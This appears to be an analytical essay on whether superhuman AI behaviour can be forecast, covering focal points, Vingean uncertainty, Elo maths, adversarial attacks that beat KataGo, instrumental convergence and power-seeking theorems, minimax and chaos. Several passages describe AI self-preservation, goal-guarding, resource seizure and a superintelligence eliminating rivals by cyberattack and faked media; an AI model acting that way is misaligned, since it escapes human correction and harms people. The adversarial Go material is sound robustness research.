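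More shared history doesn't always help people coordinate. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, gave matching problems to 308 Swiss officer candidates. Some had a classmate from their four-week course as a partner, and others had a stranger. In the first of two waves, the chance that two participants named the same year was 0.43 in the classmate group and 0.24 in the stranger group, but the advantage disappeared in the second wave. When the candidates had to pick the same slice of a pie with one white slice, the classmate group did worse (0.40 against 0.52 in the first wave). One possible reason is that people who know each other can think of more options that might stand out. Gächter and colleagues warn against generalising from these results until they have been replicated.

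### Why wants matter as well as options

The same study shows that unequal payoffs can undermine a focal point. When all three slices paid the same, players chose the white one far more than a third of the time. When Gächter and colleagues made it pay less than the others, matching fell to about chance level among both friends and strangers. If the white slice paid 9 and the others paid 10, for example, two players who both chose white would get 9 each, while two who each picked at random between the other slices would average 5. Yet each player would have reason to wonder whether the other would try for the 10. A forecaster therefore needed to know what the slices were worth to the players as well as which one stood out.

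Focal points also work less well when the players want different outcomes. In a second version of heads or tails, Schelling paid one player $3 and the other $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. Most players still chose heads, including 16 of the 22 it favoured and 15 of the 22 it didn't. But the chance of a match was (16 × 15 + 6 × 7)/22², or about 58 per cent, well below the 76 per cent in the first version. The favoured players averaged $1.66. The others averaged $1.25, the same as if everyone had tossed coins. Even so, a disfavoured player could expect only 82 cents for saying tails, against $1.45 for saying heads. The samples were small, but these payoffs suggest why people might defer to a convention that works against them.

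This kind of difficulty remains even when the parties can talk. Schelling noticed that open bargaining also tends to finish at conspicuous points, such as round numbers or the midpoint between two offers. Governments considered many formulas for sharing the cost of UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, and settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product. The United States had wanted that figure, as Schelling admitted, so its power may explain the result as well as the formula's simplicity does. He thought that both sides give way until they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat further.

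A focal point holds only if both sides want a settlement. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies on a map with a river, each wanting land but preferring to avoid a clash. About three in five drew their line exactly along the river. The rest drew 14 different lines, and when Schelling paired them across the two sides, 55 of the 56 possible pairs ended in a clash. An enemy that didn't mind losing its troops could see the river too, but would have no reason to stop there.

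This brings back some of Payne's concern about machines with unfamiliar motives, but in a form that is easier to deal with. An opponent needs to know what the machine will accept and what it will fight over, and it can learn this from the machine's past actions without sharing its feelings. The argument from interdependence implies only that others must be able to understand a strategist on matters where it needs their cooperation or surrender. Two machines could rely on conventions that no person has noticed, and both could still have good reason to stay unpredictable to their enemies.

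### An agent that needs nobody

The argument fails where other agents' choices don't affect the result. A machine mining an asteroid with nobody else in reach may face a very hard problem, but the result depends on skill and chance. Anyone predicting what the machine does would have to work from its aims, its abilities and the asteroid's properties, because focal points and conventions wouldn't help.

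A machine might also live among billions of others but be so powerful that nothing they did affected it. The payoff of each of its actions would then be the same whatever the others chose. This condition is much stricter than having one action that is always best. In a single season on the lake, overfishing is best whatever the other crew does, but a crew that overfishes still gets 4 or 1 depending on the other's choice. Likewise, a machine might be certain to defeat every army on Earth and still lose equipment in each battle. It would then have reason to want the armies to surrender and to let them know that surrender was safe.

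Some aims rule out this kind of independence. If the machine wants people to be content, or to agree freely to what it does, its payoff depends on their choices however strong it becomes. And unless it began with overwhelming power, it must have gone through a period when others could have helped or stopped it, and during that period it depended on them as any strategist does. Afterwards, people would still have to predict the machine and each other, but the machine could ignore what they thought.

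Even an agent with no outside rivals may have to coordinate with its own copies. Two copies running the same program on the same information will always make the same choice. That solves the problem of the doors, but if there are two jobs to do, both copies will go to the same one. If each tosses its own coin to choose, they will take different jobs only half the time. Serial numbers would fix this, with copy 1 taking the first job and copy 2 the second. Coordination is harder if the copies lose contact and begin to see different things, though they would still have a longer shared history to draw on than any two people have had.

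Whether identical programs would also compete depends on their goals. Their goals don't conflict if both are to keep the lake full of fish, but they do if each program's goal is to keep *itself* running and there is power for only one.

Successors are less like the original than copies are. An agent that builds a more capable successor relies on something that will choose later, knowing things its builder doesn't. The builder can leave instructions but can't receive a reply. Schelling describes another, similar case, in which a parachutist can transmit but not receive. He announces that he will stay where he is, and the other parachutist has to walk to him because both still want to meet. A successor might have no such reason to comply. If its aims have drifted from its builder's, then a builder that had no partners or rivals has created a partner, and perhaps a rival.

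## The case that a superior mind's results can be foreseen but not its moves

The argument from dependence assumes that people could understand at least some of what a superior machine was doing. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted this. Early in his career he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The encyclopedia entry Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying a similar story, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

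In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy. Animals adapt by natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection, and a machine would do it much faster still. Vinge thought speed was only part of the difference, because a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He thought a mind that was deeper as well as faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals.

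### A proof and a war story

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy tried to prove a version of Vinge's claim. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

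This rules out a perfect forecaster, but Vinge's claim was much broader. A person who correctly predicts half of a machine's decisions hasn't become as smart as the machine, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an American and a Chinese superintelligence destroying each other in 2030, invisibly and within hours, leaving people with seventeenth-century technology and no idea which side won. He calls this "phantasmal war". Its main target is a society's shared sense of what is real, and people might lose such a war without noticing it had happened.

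Yet Zweibelson expects a superintelligence to eliminate any rival about to emerge, and he lists methods it might use, including cyberattacks, faked media and the collapse of financial markets. If he is right, people could foresee the aim and the result but could not follow the fighting, which is a much weaker claim than that they could foresee nothing.

### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed *Singularity and Predictability*, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent machines competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. And because people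 would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would then determine how it changed the world.

Each of these predictions depends on a further assumption. The prediction about space assumes that a machine would want more resources whatever its aim, as the fourth position claims. The one about economics is no use if there is only one machine, and Bostrom suspected there might be. The one about values assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intended. Even then, someone who knew that a machine wanted as much happiness as possible wouldn't know what it would build.

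Vinge noticed that the commentators attacked his claim of unknowability more than any other. Hanson had argued that any creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. He still felt the strong claim was right, but he defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past.

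Vinge had compared people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. In the email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney considered a similar comparison with insects. A butterfly has no idea what a person is thinking, but its instinct to avoid large animals works well enough against people with nets. Finney concluded that lesser minds can predict the parts of a greater mind's behaviour that they can represent. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because butterflies owe that instinct to a very long history of encounters with large animals, and people would have no such history with superhuman machines when they met the first one.

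### Why confidence in the result can rise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, drew a more exact distinction in a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy also quotes, describing a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". This is now called Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

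The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By the reasoning of Yampolskiy's proof, nobody who played worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, could predict all its moves. But the programmers knew that it would try to win and was very good at it.

Chess ratings put a number on that kind of confidence. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

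1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Between equals *d* is 0, and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who can't guess a single move can still use the formula, because it needs only the two ratings, and those come from past results. Confidence also grows with the length of the contest. If there are no draws, a player who wins each game with probability 0.91 wins a best-of-three match with probability 0.98.

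Someone can know little about each move and still know a lot about what the moves add up to. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random in those proportions. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, and your position is worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably just a mistake. Your forecast of the result therefore depends on knowing how the player chooses its moves, which your forecasts of the individual moves don't capture.

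### Where the forecast needs help

Predicting that a machine will win is useful only if the forecaster knows what it is trying to win. A machine negotiating a treaty for a government might want the best possible terms or a signature by Friday. The more skilled it is, the more confident we can be that it will get what it wants, and the more wrong we will be about the treaty if we have mistaken its aim. Arbital suggests inferring what an agent wants from the outcomes it has repeatedly brought about. That works for a chess program that has played thousands of games, but it would work less well for a machine in its first war.

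Predicting the result also requires knowing the rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players surround territory with stones, and the game ends when both pass. One of the attacking programs got KataGo to pass when KataGo seemed to be far ahead. But under the rules KataGo was using, an area didn't count as its territory if enemy stones were still inside, even stones that human players would normally agree to remove as lost. KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games with its lookahead switched off, which made it about as good as one of Europe's top 100 players, not superhuman. Someone who judged the board as people usually do would have named the wrong winner. That mistake was easy to correct because the rules were written down, but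 there are no written rules for deciding who has won a war.

Superiority over humans also doesn't help predict the result when two superior machines meet. If two players each gain 1,000 rating points, both become more certain to beat any human, but *d* is still 0 in the games between them. A general in Zweibelson's story could have known that either machine would defeat every human army, but he could not have inferred from this which machine would survive.

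### What the argument leaves predictable

The Deep Blue argument rules out a perfect list of moves, but it allows good guesses. In many chess positions only one move avoids losing the queen, and a decent amateur can see it. Suppose she correctly predicts nine in ten of a champion's moves. Over a game of 40 moves she will be wrong about four times on average, and if her errors are independent, her chance of getting the whole game right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. She could still lose every game, because the moves she misses may be the ones that decide it. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. Exact prediction is also possible in a simple enough game. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because ordinary players already know how to play it perfectly.

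People can also use machines to predict machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to prediction "without machine aid", and a reader commenting on the entry asks whether a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand. In principle she could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second she would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation. Another computer running the same program could predict its moves in time.

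Wang and colleagues' program for attacking KataGo could consult KataGo's neural network, both during training and while choosing its moves in a game, to see how KataGo would probably reply. One version simulated KataGo's replies completely. A commander could do the same with an enemy's machine if he had a copy of it and knew what information it was receiving. Its owners would have good reason to keep both secret, or to have the machine make some choices at random.

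### Understanding a move afterwards

People may be able to understand a move that nobody foresaw. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although they were the same species. This is good evidence about the limits of foresight, but weaker evidence that people could never understand a superior mind's methods, because a tenth-century scholar with a patient teacher could probably have learned how a radio works.

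The best evidence so far comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human play, and kept the ones they could teach to a weaker version of the network. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

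Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A bigger limitation is that Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that another network could learn, which made it more likely that people could learn them too. Their experiment shows that people can grasp some of what a superhuman player knows, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is beyond them.

A machine can also provide a summary that is easier to follow than its moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will own each part of the board to measure the tension in a position. Tension rose and fell in much the same way over a game whether KataGo searched briefly or ten times as deeply. A spectator could use this measure to see when a game was becoming critical, but not why a particular move was good.

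An explanation of a move after the fact is useful only if there is still time to act on it. A grandmaster can study last week's game before playing the next one. In the kind of war Zweibelson imagines, which machines finish within hours, people might fully understand the decisive move, but only after they had lost.

### When odd play beats a superhuman program

The forecast "it will win" can also fail in a game with fixed rules and a known aim. After the trick with passing, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker against the corrected version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, apparently before KataGo detected the danger. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without lookahead. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 per cent, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which made KataGo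 much stronger than the best human players. A version of KataGo without the passing fix still lost 72 per cent of its games when it searched ten million positions a move.

Most amateurs could beat the attacker. Yet its 95.7 per cent win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo rating about 540 points above KataGo's. KataGo was already far above every human, so an amateur should have had almost no chance against the attacker. Elo ratings can't describe this because they give each player a single number, which assumes that anyone who beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one. That assumption was reasonable for the opponents KataGo usually met, but not for one trained only to find KataGo's mistakes.

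Self-play training did not rid KataGo of such weaknesses. Its copies presumably all had the same blind spot, so playing each other did little to correct it. In an idealised form, self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game, and a player at equilibrium can't be exploited, but KataGo's actual training fell short of this.

The weakness was also hard to repair. KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but the basic problem remained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One had KataGo play practice games starting from positions that arose in the attack. Another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced its neural network with one of a different design. The defended programs could resist attacks they had trained against, but newly trained attackers beat all three. These programs date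 from 2022 to 2024, and a better method may have produced a more robust one since.

Superior skill is still a useful guide to results in general. KataGo would still have beaten virtually any person who played ordinary Go against it. But forecasters have to specify which opponents they mean, because a machine's record against past opponents may be a poor predictor of how it will do against an opponent that has studied it closely.

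The attackers had two advantages that an enemy in a real conflict might lack. They could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats, so the same trap worked hundreds of times. A machine that adapted during a conflict would probably lose to it less often. But the attack, without further training, also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. So an army that couldn't practise against the machine it faced might still find a weakness by practising against a similar machine.

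## The case that some behaviour follows from capability alone

A forecaster who is sure that a superior machine will achieve its goals still has to work out what they are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that people could do this in part even if the machine's mind were nothing like theirs, but he didn't think its intelligence would determine its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. In his orthogonality thesis, he proposed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human values.

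### Design, inheritance and convergence

Bostrom identified three ways to predict a machine's behaviour. The most direct is to ask what its designers intended. If they are competent enough to give a machine the goal they choose, someone who knows what they want can predict that goal before the machine exists. A government could do this for its own machine, but for an enemy's it would need to know what orders the engineers had and how well they carried them out.

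A machine's behaviour might also be predictable if it inherits human motives. A machine made by copying a particular person's brain into software might keep that person's motives even after engineers made it far more intelligent. Bostrom cautioned that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. Language models may inherit human habits more loosely, because they learn from human writing.

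The remaining way to predict a machine's behaviour requires no knowledge of its origins, because it relies on means that would help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems to try to model and improve themselves, and to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for a few exceptions that would want to change their own goals.

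Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without feeling any drive to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals. He called his own version instrumental convergence, and listed five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gets faster hardware.

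He also gave exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable expert advisers might also have little use for more intelligence. Acquiring resources is worthwhile only if an agent gains more than it uses up in getting them, though Bostrom expected mature technology to let agents get them with very little. Even a machine whose goals concerned only one small region of space could then use material from elsewhere to defend it.

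Bostrom claimed only that these means were predictable, not the actions a machine would take to secure them. If he is right, a forecaster can expect a machine to seek more computing power without knowing whether it will buy chips, steal them or design better ones.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0 to these three final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. A machine that chooses only by the reward of its final state will therefore stay on in the other four. The count is the same for any three different rewards.

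Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into a general theory. Their machine lives in a world with a finite number of states. It always knows which state it is in, and it chooses actions that move it between states, sometimes with an element of chance. It collects a reward *R*(*s*) whenever it is in state *s*, and a reward that arrives *t* steps later counts for only γ^*t* as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Let *V*\*(*s*, γ) be the most reward it can expect in total if it starts from *s* and plays perfectly. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

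POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is an average over the reward functions the machine might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the machine already is, and the fraction in front turns a growing total into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2. A state from which the machine can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has power 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

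The theorem itself doesn't depend on random rewards. Each plan the machine could follow from *s* produces a pattern of visits, recording how often it would be in each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern available from another state, *s*′, into one available from *s*. Then *s* offers at least as many options as *s*′. Now take any probability distribution *D* over reward functions, and produce further distributions *D*′ by reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues proved that for every γ

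#{*D*′ : POWER(*s*) > POWER(*s*′)} ≥ #{*D*′ : POWER(*s*) < POWER(*s*′)},

where # means "the number of". The proof works by pairing. Whenever *s*′ has more power under one assignment of rewards, swapping the labels produces another assignment under which *s* has more. So if the assignments voted, *s* could not lose.

They proved similar results about what the machine does. If it maximises its average reward over the long run and must choose between two separate sets of places to end up, at least as many assignments of reward favour the larger set as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die immediately, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

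These results apply to machines that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to less perfect machines but didn't prove it, and wrote that they had not shown mathematically that a superintelligence would seek power. Even in their model, seeking power isn't always the best choice. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of random reward functions because the extra options lie on a detour.

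### Having a thing and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that just because something would be useful to a machine doesn't mean the machine will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way and develop advanced technology.

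Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown, to see what follows from rationality alone. He assigns each way *W* the world might turn out a random number *D*(*W*), which measures how well *W* satisfies her desires. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same mean. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

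With three or more acts, small biases appear. Sia's expected utility for an act is the average of *D*(*W*) over its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If an act is certain to produce one result, its expected utility varies as widely as *D*(*W*). If it could produce four results with equal probability, its expected utility is an average of four independent numbers, so its standard deviation is half as large. The certain act is therefore more likely to have either the highest or the lowest expected utility. In Gallow's example, Sia has a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts. He also proves that when there are *n* acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2^(*n*−1). With three acts that minimum is 25 per cent, so a forecaster who knows nothing of Sia's desires can never give one of them more than 50 per cent.

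Gallow finds that Sia has two other biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't tell what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

Much of this depends on drawing the desires independently. Suppose that Sia could make 1,000 paperclips either from wire she had bought or from wire she had stolen. An agent that wanted only paperclips would value both results equally, and would take whichever wire was easier to get. Gallow's model treats the two results as different worlds with unrelated values, so the wire can't serve a single aim in both. He chose this approach because real agents can care about how they get things. A machine that loves calculating pi may not want to break off and seize more computers.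 Turner and colleagues instead attach rewards to states, regardless of how the machine reached them. The disagreement is therefore partly about what machines will want, and decision theory can't settle that. Resources will be useful in many situations if training produces aims that concern only a few features of the outcome, but in far fewer if the aims also depend on how the outcome comes about.

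Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how much a machine would sacrifice for power. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predictions of disaster have to assume that a machine would permanently disempower humanity to gain options, not just that it likes having them.

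Thorstad also objects to predicting a machine's behaviour by counting the states open to it. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can move among freely but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make machines harmless by telling them about it. If instead a sophisticated machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

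This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, because the count depends on how someone divides the world into states. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's original argument. However many states Dreamland has, a machine with a goal in the outside world, such as clean rivers, can do more to achieve it while running than while switched off or in Dreamland.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about any actual machine by counting reassigned rewards, because a machine acts on the rewards it has. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more hopeful. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then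 asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during months of unsupervised work, but the exchange shows that a machine can take account of more than its literal instructions.

Other critics question the reasoning behind the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the alarming versions of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be right about what rationality requires, but a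 forecaster needs to predict behaviour. A machine that chooses its actions by their effect on its current goal will usually resist losing that goal, even if giving it up wouldn't be irrational.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney takes a position between the thesis and its critics. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, a machine would gain more power to conquer from an army but more power to discover from a laboratory, so the thesis alone can't predict which it would choose. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

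### Seizing, buying or leaving alone

Most of Bostrom's examples involve a machine without serious rivals. He warned that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood, and might considerably qualify his conclusions. For example, suppose a machine wants a mine worth 100 to it, and the owner would sell for 60. Buying the mine gains the machine 40. Seizing it succeeds with probability *p*, and the fighting costs the machine 30 whoever wins, so the average gain is 100*p* − 30. Seizing is better than buying only if *p* is above 0.7. If the owner refuses to sell, seizing is better than doing nothing whenever *p* is above 0.3.

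Now suppose the owner would destroy the machine if the attack failed, and the machine values what it could do by surviving at 200. Seizing the mine is then worth 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) − 30 = 300*p* − 230. This beats buying only if *p* is above 0.9, and beats doing nothing only if *p* is above about 0.77. If the owner won't sell and the chance of success is even, the machine would attack only if it could survive failure.

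In all these cases the machine would rather have the mine, as Bostrom's thesis predicts. Whether it fights, trades or defers depends on its strength, the price and what the owner would do. The means on Bostrom's list can also conflict, as they do here, where the wish for resources favours attacking but the wish to survive favours restraint. Repeated dealings would make prediction harder still, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria.

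Even a machine that prefers to keep its goals may have reason to change them. It may miss good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its side, so Bostrom suggested that it might adopt keeping its word as a new final goal and let others verify the change. A forecaster who expected every machine to guard its goals would be wrong about a machine that did this.

The prediction becomes sharper if the machine is so strong that *p* is 1 and fighting costs it nothing. It then gains 100 by seizing the mine and 40 by buying it. This is close to the situation in which Tarsney expects convergence to be most informative. But as Gallow points out, whether fighting costs the machine nothing depends partly on its aims, since a cost is something an agent doesn't want. A machine that minded harming the owner would still have a reason to buy the mine.

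### A guarantee against any opponent

Game theory makes another kind of prediction without a model of anyone's mind. It concerns the limits on what an opponent can achieve, and not what the opponent wants. Consider a zero-sum game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the number where they meet:

| | First column | Second column |
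|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks the same row can lose 1 every time. Suppose instead that he picks the first row with probability *p*. Against the first column he averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, and against the second he averages −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*. The first average rises with *p* and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, which is when 5*p* = 2, or *p* = 2/5. He then averages 0.2 against either column.

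The column player can't do anything about this. If she picks the first column with probability *q*, the row player's average is

*v*(*p*, *q*) = 5*pq* − 2*p* − 2*q* + 1,

and putting *p* = 2/5 makes the terms in *q* cancel, leaving 0.2. She could have studied him for years or be a superhuman machine, and he would still average 0.2. She has a guarantee of her own, though, because by setting *q* = 2/5 she can stop him from averaging more than that.

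The minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, establishes that the two guarantees always meet in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices:

max over *p* of min over *q* of *v*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *v*(*p*, *q*).

In larger games, *p* and *q* are lists of probabilities. The left side is the most the row player can guarantee himself, the right side is the least the column player can hold him to, and their common value is the minimax value of the game.

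The guarantee holds only on average. If the column player always picks the first column, the row player can expect to be 20 ahead after 100 rounds, but he has about a 9 per cent chance of being behind. The guarantee also requires that the column player cannot predict his random choices. If she could, she would answer the first row with the second column and the second row with the first, and he would lose 1 every round. The guaranteed strategy can also win less than another would. Against someone who always picks the second column, he could do better by always picking the second row, which would win him 1 a round.

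Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, provides a real case. Two players each hold two hidden cards and can bet and raise only by fixed amounts. The game has more than 300 trillion decision points. In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues described a near-solution, the first for a non-trivial game with hidden information that people play competitively. Their program played against itself repeatedly. After each pass, it calculated how much better every available action would have done, and used the running totals to set the probability of each action in the next pass.

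The resulting strategy isn't perfect, but Bowling and colleagues calculated how far short it fell. An opponent who knew it completely and replied as well as possible would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards.) Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not be statistically confident of being ahead. This calculation is much stronger evidence that a strategy is hard to beat than a long winning record. KataGo had an excellent record at Go, but nobody had calculated how badly it could do against its worst possible opponent, and Wang and colleagues' attackers beat it.

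### Where the guarantee stops

A minimax strategy protects a player only in the game it was calculated for. KataGo lost to the passing trick under rules that score the board differently from how people usually do. The poker program assumes that raises have fixed sizes and that nobody can see its cards. Its calculation doesn't cover an opponent who can raise by any amount or who has bribed the dealer. In war and diplomacy, a superhuman opponent would be especially likely to find a move that nobody had listed.

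Adding a third player can also remove the protection. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them secretly agree before each round to show the same randomly chosen side, the third differs from them half the time and pays 2 when he does. He loses an average of 1 a round, however he chooses his side. The payoffs still add up to zero, but his result depends on whether the others have made a deal.

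Shared interests make the guarantee less useful, even where it still holds. Few real conflicts are zero-sum, as Schelling argued. Each crew on the shared lake can guarantee itself 1 a season by overfishing. To get 3, which requires both crews to hold back, it has to give up that guarantee and judge what the other crew will do.

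## The case that no intelligence can foresee very far

Most plans, unlike a minimax strategy, require foresight. A fleet sails because its commander expects calm seas, and a government borrows because it expects growth. According to the fifth position, the world itself limits how far ahead anyone can see, so a machine that outthinks people may not see much further than they do.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew enough about the present to calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay by Heninger and Johnson for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no such mind is possible. The essay assumes a machine with unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. That machine still could not measure the present perfectly, and in some systems even a tiny error soon ruins a forecast.

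### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by δ. After a time *t* the error is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon:

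*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Better instruments make δ smaller, but they lengthen the horizon only by the logarithm of the improvement. A cleverer forecaster can't change λ just by thinking, because it belongs to the system.

If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one can see about ten days ahead (ln(1,000)/ln 2). A machine that measured a million times more precisely would gain about 20 more days (ln(1,000,000)/ln 2). To gain another 20, it would have to improve its precision a millionfold again.

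*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, demonstrates the limits of prediction with a simple equation. A number starts at 0.5, and every second a computer squares it and subtracts 1.9. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends that to 74 seconds, which is consistent with errors doubling about every 1.25 seconds. Measuring to the Planck length, which the paper treats as the finest measurement physics allows, makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as the original 49 seconds.

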